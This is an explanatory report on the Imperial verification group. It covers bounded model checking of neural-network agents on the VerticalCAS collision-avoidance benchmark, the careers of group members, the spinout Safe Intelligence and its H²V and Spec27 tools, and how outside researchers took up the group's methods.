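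Akintunde and colleagues made the problem solvable by restricting the logic to statements about a fixed number of steps, such as "on every path, the system is safe after k steps". The restricted problem is still PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It is also in coNExpTime, so a computer given the right hint can confirm a violation in exponential time. Checking only safety over k steps is coNP-complete, so a computer can confirm a given violation quickly but may take a long time to find one.

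Their benchmark is VerticalCAS, a prototype system that advises a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. It consists of nine networks, one for each possible previous piece of advice, with 100 hidden units each. Let h be the other aircraft's altitude relative to the pilot's own, in feet, v the pilot's rate of climb in feet per second, and a the pilot's acceleration. One second later,

h′ = h − v − a/2 and v′ = v + a.

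Suppose the other aircraft is 129 feet below and the pilot is descending at 22.5 feet per second. The networks output a climb advisory, and the pilot responds with an upward acceleration of 8.05 feet per second squared, a quarter of gravity.

- After one second: h = −129 + 22.5 − 4.025 = −110.525 and v = −14.45.
- After two seconds: h = −110.525 + 14.45 − 4.025 = −100.1 and v = −6.4.

The vertical gap must be more than 100 feet, so both steps pass, the second one barely. After three seconds the gap is about 97.7 feet, and the tool reports a violation.

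In the model, the pilot has three possible accelerations whenever the advice calls for a change, so there are 3ᵏ paths over k steps, or 729 over six. A real pilot could also choose values in between, which the proof does not cover. The tool can put every path into one large MILP or solve a smaller one for each path, eight at a time. With the smaller MILPs, it took about 0.6 seconds to check one step and 9 to 13 minutes to check six. With the large one, it did not finish checking six steps within two hours.

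In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues extended the model to several agents. Each agent uses a neural network for perception and written rules to choose its action, as in a car that recognises a pedestrian with a network and brakes by rule. They tested the method on two aircraft, each with its own VerticalCAS, that started less than 100 feet apart vertically. They checked whether one pilot had a strategy that guaranteed a safe gap after k seconds, whatever the other pilot did.

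One-step checks took less than a second. From four steps on, only the single large MILP produced answers within an hour, and only for two of the four starting positions. For those two, it took under ten seconds even for five steps. This reverses the earlier result, and the paper leaves open how to tell in advance which encoding will be faster. The model uses MCMAS's default and lets a pilot act differently in situations that look the same from the cockpit, so "has a strategy" is a weaker claim here than it might seem.

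### What a bounded proof leaves open

A proof of safety for six seconds does not cover the seventh. In the benchmark, a check that stopped at two seconds would have passed the descent worked out above, which fails at three. Checking only one late moment can also mislead. In the steepest descent tested, the aircraft was too close from two seconds to five and clear again at six, so a check of the sixth second alone passes. An engineer who wants safety throughout has to specify it at every step, which the bounded logic allows.

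Six seconds is also too short to cover this encounter. The aircraft start 25 seconds away from passing each other, so at the three-second "violation" they are still 22 seconds apart horizontally and in no immediate danger of colliding. The danger comes at around step 25, by which time there could be about 850 billion paths.

Akintunde and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to find "shallow bugs", failures that occur within a few steps. It does this well, and the parallel version found every violation in the single-pilot test in under four seconds. However, the method falls well short of guaranteeing safety for a whole flight.

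Engineers can sometimes prove that a system will always be safe by reasoning about a single step. They find a set of states that includes every starting state and no unsafe one, then prove that no single step can take the system out of the set. The system therefore never reaches an unsafe state. Such sets can be hard to find, and the undecidability result means that no method can succeed for every system. The VerticalCAS experiments do not try this approach. Other researchers work with an overestimate of the set of states a system can reach, which usually takes less computation but can raise false alarms.

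Progress since 2020 seems to have been modest. A longer journal version of the undecidability and bounded-logic work appeared in 2022. In 2023, Kouvaros still described scale as the main obstacle. He left systems with any number of neural agents, which would join the two halves of this research, to future work. Imperial's software page includes four tools for agents with neural components, all from 2018 to 2020, but none for agents driven by vision-language models, the group's current interest. The largest networks in the VerticalCAS tests had 315 hidden units each, and those checks timed out after four steps.

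## Where members went and what others took up

Several of the people who built these tools now work for Safe Intelligence, the company Lomuscio founded in 2021. Others have taken university posts, and Kouvaros has done both.

### Careers after the group

Kouvaros studied computer engineering at Patras in Greece, where he wrote a thesis on predicting interactions between proteins. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he took a Master's degree at Imperial in 2011, completed his doctorate under Lomuscio in 2016 and taught at the University of Cyprus in 2017. He then spent five years as a postdoc in the group, working on the DARPA programme. He joined Safe Intelligence in 2022 to lead its work on verification, and became an assistant professor at the University of Limassol in Cyprus in 2023.

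Sources differ on his exact position at the company. The University of Limassol's *trainer profile* describes him as a co-founder and research consultant, but the company's funding announcement names only Lomuscio as founder. An unofficial copy of its team page from April 2026, *Making AI safe and secure*, lists him as Principal Research Scientist. He says his work implements several core components of the company's verification engine, so he has done more than advise.

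Henriksen joined the company straight from his doctorate. In December 2023 he told STAI CDT (2023), the centre that had trained him, that he was working full-time at the company and would continue his research on robustness. He was the centre's first graduate. He wrote a paper with Kouvaros, Brückner and Lomuscio for AAAI 2025, a large AI conference, according to the University of Limassol's *Δρ Παναγιώτης Κούβαρος*. The April 2026 copy of the team page doesn't include him, so he may have left by then.

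Akintunde had been at Imperial since 2013, first as an undergraduate in mathematics and computing. Lomuscio supervised his doctorate and his final-year undergraduate project, which used model checking for planning (finding actions that achieve a stated goal). As a doctoral student, Akintunde also organised the group's weekly seminars. According to his old Imperial website, he defended his dissertation on 27 April 2021 and then moved to the Department of Informatics at King's College London. The site describes verification as his "previous research", so he may have changed subject when he moved.

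Among the postdocs, Elena Botoeva seems to have gone to the University of Kent. Kent's research repository holds the journal paper on neural agents that she wrote with Akintunde and colleagues. She is the most likely reason it is there, since by then Akintunde had moved to King's, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio were at Imperial.

Two of Lomuscio's co-authors hold academic posts in the field. Francesco Belardinelli is a senior lecturer at Imperial College London and runs a separate lab there, according to the college's *Current members*. His students work mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. One studies "shielding", which blocks a learning agent's unsafe actions before it takes them. Mehran Hosseini is one of six researchers named in the University of Manchester's *Autonomy and verification*, which describes a group working on robots, self-driving vehicles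 and decision-making software.

### Safe Intelligence

The company sells command-line tools and a platform that look for inputs on which a customer's model fails, then retrain the model to remove the weaknesses. It calls the retraining "robustification". According to Amadeus Capital Partners' *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to deliver advanced validation for reliable AI* (2025), the tools work on neural networks and decision trees that handle images or tables of data.

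Lending is one of the company's main examples. Suppose a bank's model approves an applicant with an income of £40,000 and debts of £5,000. The bank may want to know whether the model would still approve that person for every combination of income within £500 and debts within £200 of those figures. This is a local robustness problem with two inputs instead of hundreds of pixels, so it is much easier for complete methods to solve. Tables of data therefore look like a sensible market for verification, even though researchers give image networks more attention. Silverman reported that the company was also working with partners on systems to control autonomous cargo aircraft.

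Amadeus led the £4.15 million seed round in February 2025. Vsquared Ventures, an existing investor, and OTB Ventures, a new one, also took part. Steven Willmott, who had run product and engineering at the company, became chief executive. He has a doctorate in AI and had founded 3scale, a software company that Red Hat bought. Lomuscio is chief technology officer.

The April 2026 copy of the company's team page lists thirteen staff and two advisers. All four research scientists on the staff have come from Lomuscio's group: Kouvaros, Brückner, Atri Sharma and Yanghao Zhang. Lomuscio's university page also listed Zhang as research staff in early 2026, so he may have worked for both or just moved. The company is probably the main route by which the group's methods reach paying users, but it's weak evidence of outside adoption because the people applying the methods are largely the people who developed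 them.

The company reported in 2025 that it had validated image classifiers with up to 300 million adjustable parameters, according to *BDD, ADR, PRD, WTF* (2026), a page by the conference organiser AI Engineer about a talk by one of the company's staff. The company's research includes H²V, a method that assesses whether a network tolerates rotating, scaling and shifting an image.

H²V combines two ideas from optimisation. The first is a space-filling curve, a single line that winds through a region so thoroughly that it reaches every point. Each point on the line stands for one combination of, say, rotation and scale, so a search over several quantities becomes a search along one line. The second is a Hölder condition, which limits how fast a quantity can change. If f(t) is the margin by which the network gives the right answer at point t on the line, and the engineer is varying N quantities,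 the condition is

|f(s) − f(t)| ≤ H·|s − t|^(1/N)

for some constant H. Take two quantities, H = 2 and a margin of 0.6 at t = 0.5. The margin must stay positive wherever 2√|s − 0.5| is less than 0.6, which means everywhere within 0.09 of that point. One run of the network has therefore covered everything from 0.41 to 0.59. If enough runs have good margins, the stretches they cover join up and the whole line is safe.

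A method of this kind only has to run the network, without encoding its units, which helps explain how it could handle 300 million parameters. But it suits only changes described by a few numbers. With four quantities instead of two, the same margin covers a distance of only 0.0081 on each side. With hundreds of independent pixels, the distance would be practically zero. The 300 million figure therefore isn't comparable with VeriNet's 56,384 units, which come from a test that let every pixel change independently. The guarantee also needs a large enough value of H. An engineer who guesses too low could miss a failure between two runs, and AI Engineer notes that the method's soundness depends on specified conditions.

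### A product that tests agents

In 2026 the company opened early access to Spec27, a product for checking AI applications and agents built on language models. The customer writes a specification of what the agent should do, and Spec27 generates tests from it. An airline might require that its assistant never promise a refund after departure. Spec27 could then produce many versions of a refund request, some reworded and some designed to trick the assistant, and check the replies.

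Spec27 departs from the group's research because it tests agents and does not prove anything about them. Willmott, the chief executive, gives the reasons in *Spec27*. Language models and their range of possible inputs are very large, and customers often have no access to the underlying model. Without the weights, a verifier has nothing to turn into constraints. Spec27 does keep the specification from verification. In *Spec-Driven Testing for Agents With A Brain the Size of A Planet*, Willmott (2026) argues that a specification remains useful when a customer replaces the model or the software around it, whereas a fixed set of test questions may not capture what the agent is supposed to do.

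If an agent passes 1,000 tests drawn at random from the requests it will really receive, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%, since an agent that failed more often would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. But even at a rate below 0.3%, an assistant that handles a million requests could fail thousands of times. Tests designed to trick the agent can reveal weaknesses, but they don't give a failure rate because they aren't a random sample.

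At launch, Spec27's developers said it worked best on single exchanges. It did not fully support longer conversations, and they still planned to improve how it handles an agent's use of tools. Those gaps matter for agents that run business workflows, because their mistakes can build up over many steps. Spec27 also has a free competitor in Inspect, an open-source platform. UKTN's *Imperial spinout building AI model testing system raises £4m* (2025) points out that the UK government's AI Security Institute uses Inspect to test language models.

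### Boeing

Boeing is the group's best-documented industrial partner. Dragos Margineantu, the company's AI Chief Technologist, co-wrote papers with the group in 2021 and 2023. The 2021 paper analysed neural networks used in aircraft. The 2023 paper, which Kouvaros lists as *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, is about a network that picks out key points in an image so that software can work out an aircraft's position and orientation.

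Margineantu visited Imperial for a small workshop on 12 January 2023, according to SAIL. Members gave short talks on verifying robustness, formulating robustness properties, making networks resist attacks, and other kinds of network. He gave feedback from an aviation perspective. An engineer's view is especially useful when formulating properties, because a proof about the wrong set of lighting changes is of little use to a pilot. Two joint papers and a visit are evidence of shared research, but they don't establish that Boeing relies on the tools to approve aircraft.

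### Uptake in agent verification

MCMAS has probably had more influence outside Imperial than anything else the group has made for agents. SAIL distributes it with a manual under an open-source licence. Wojciech Jamroga's team at the Polish Academy of Sciences has compared its own tools with MCMAS for checking what agents with limited information can achieve.

The field is small, and many of the people in it have worked together. Lomuscio's collaborators include Ron van der Meyden, who helped develop MCK, the checker that MCMAS outperformed on the dining cryptographers problem. They also include Wojciech Penczek, whose team built another checker, VerICS. Recognition within such a small, connected field is weaker evidence of wider use than it would be in a larger one.

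For systems that involve chance, the usual tool is PRISM, developed by researchers at Birmingham and Oxford, rather than MCMAS. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, now in the Manchester group that Hosseini joined, helped develop a way to check an agent's actual program. MCMAS needs a separate model, which an engineer may write incorrectly. Checking the program avoids that risk but usually takes longer because the checker has to work through the details of the code.

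There is less evidence that others took up cutoffs. Kouvaros reports that his 2016 article with Lomuscio on systems of any size was among the three most downloaded that year in *Artificial Intelligence*, a leading journal. He also gave invited talks on the subject in France and Poland. The downloads and invitations show that other researchers were interested, but not whether anyone used the method to check a real swarm.

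Few researchers work on verifying agents that contain neural networks. STAI CDT's *Verification of autonomous agents in uncertain environments*, a proposal for a doctoral project, describes considerable progress on verifying single decisions by neural networks and some extension to one agent acting over time. It calls the case of several agents "a largely unexplored research area", with a few exceptions. This suggests that the group's 2020 work with two aircraft was early and that few people followed it up. Lomuscio helped to found the centre, so it isn't an independent judge of the group's importance, but it had no obvious reason to understate how much research existed.

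### Uptake in neural network verification

The group was among the first to verify networks with mixed-integer programming. Chih-Hong Cheng and colleagues at fortiss, a research institute in Munich, published a similar encoding in the same year as Lomuscio and Maganti. Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake at MIT then made the approach much faster in their tool MIPVerify, chiefly by computing tighter ranges for the units' inputs. Researchers at Stanford included NSVerify in NeuralVerification.jl, a library of simple implementations for comparing verification methods. The group's encoding came into common use in the field, though later users could have got the idea from several places. The mixed-integer encoding in α,β-CROWN could also have come from any of these sources.

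Outside teams also produced much of what the group built on. The properties that Venus had to prove about the ACAS Xu networks come from Reluplex, a verifier developed at Stanford. VeriNet's symbolic intervals extend a technique that Columbia researchers used in ReluVal and Neurify. VeriNet added a better way to enclose each unit and the gradient search for failures.

Bound propagation, the general name for methods that carry bounds through a network as VeriNet does, became the standard approach for larger networks. Other leading tools adopted versions that grew out of work outside the group, notably DeepPoly from ETH Zurich and CROWN from a team in the United States. These methods compute their bounds without a general-purpose solver, and most of their arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly. A mixed-integer solver gains much less from that hardware.

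The group has moved in the same direction. In 2022 Kouvaros and Lomuscio supervised a Master's project by Hao Huang on keeping interval arithmetic sound despite rounding on graphics processors. SAIL now lists bound propagation among the methods in Venus. The 2025 paper by Kouvaros, Brückner, Henriksen and Lomuscio is about back-substitution, in which a bound-propagation tool rewrites a unit's bounds in terms of successively earlier layers until only the inputs remain.
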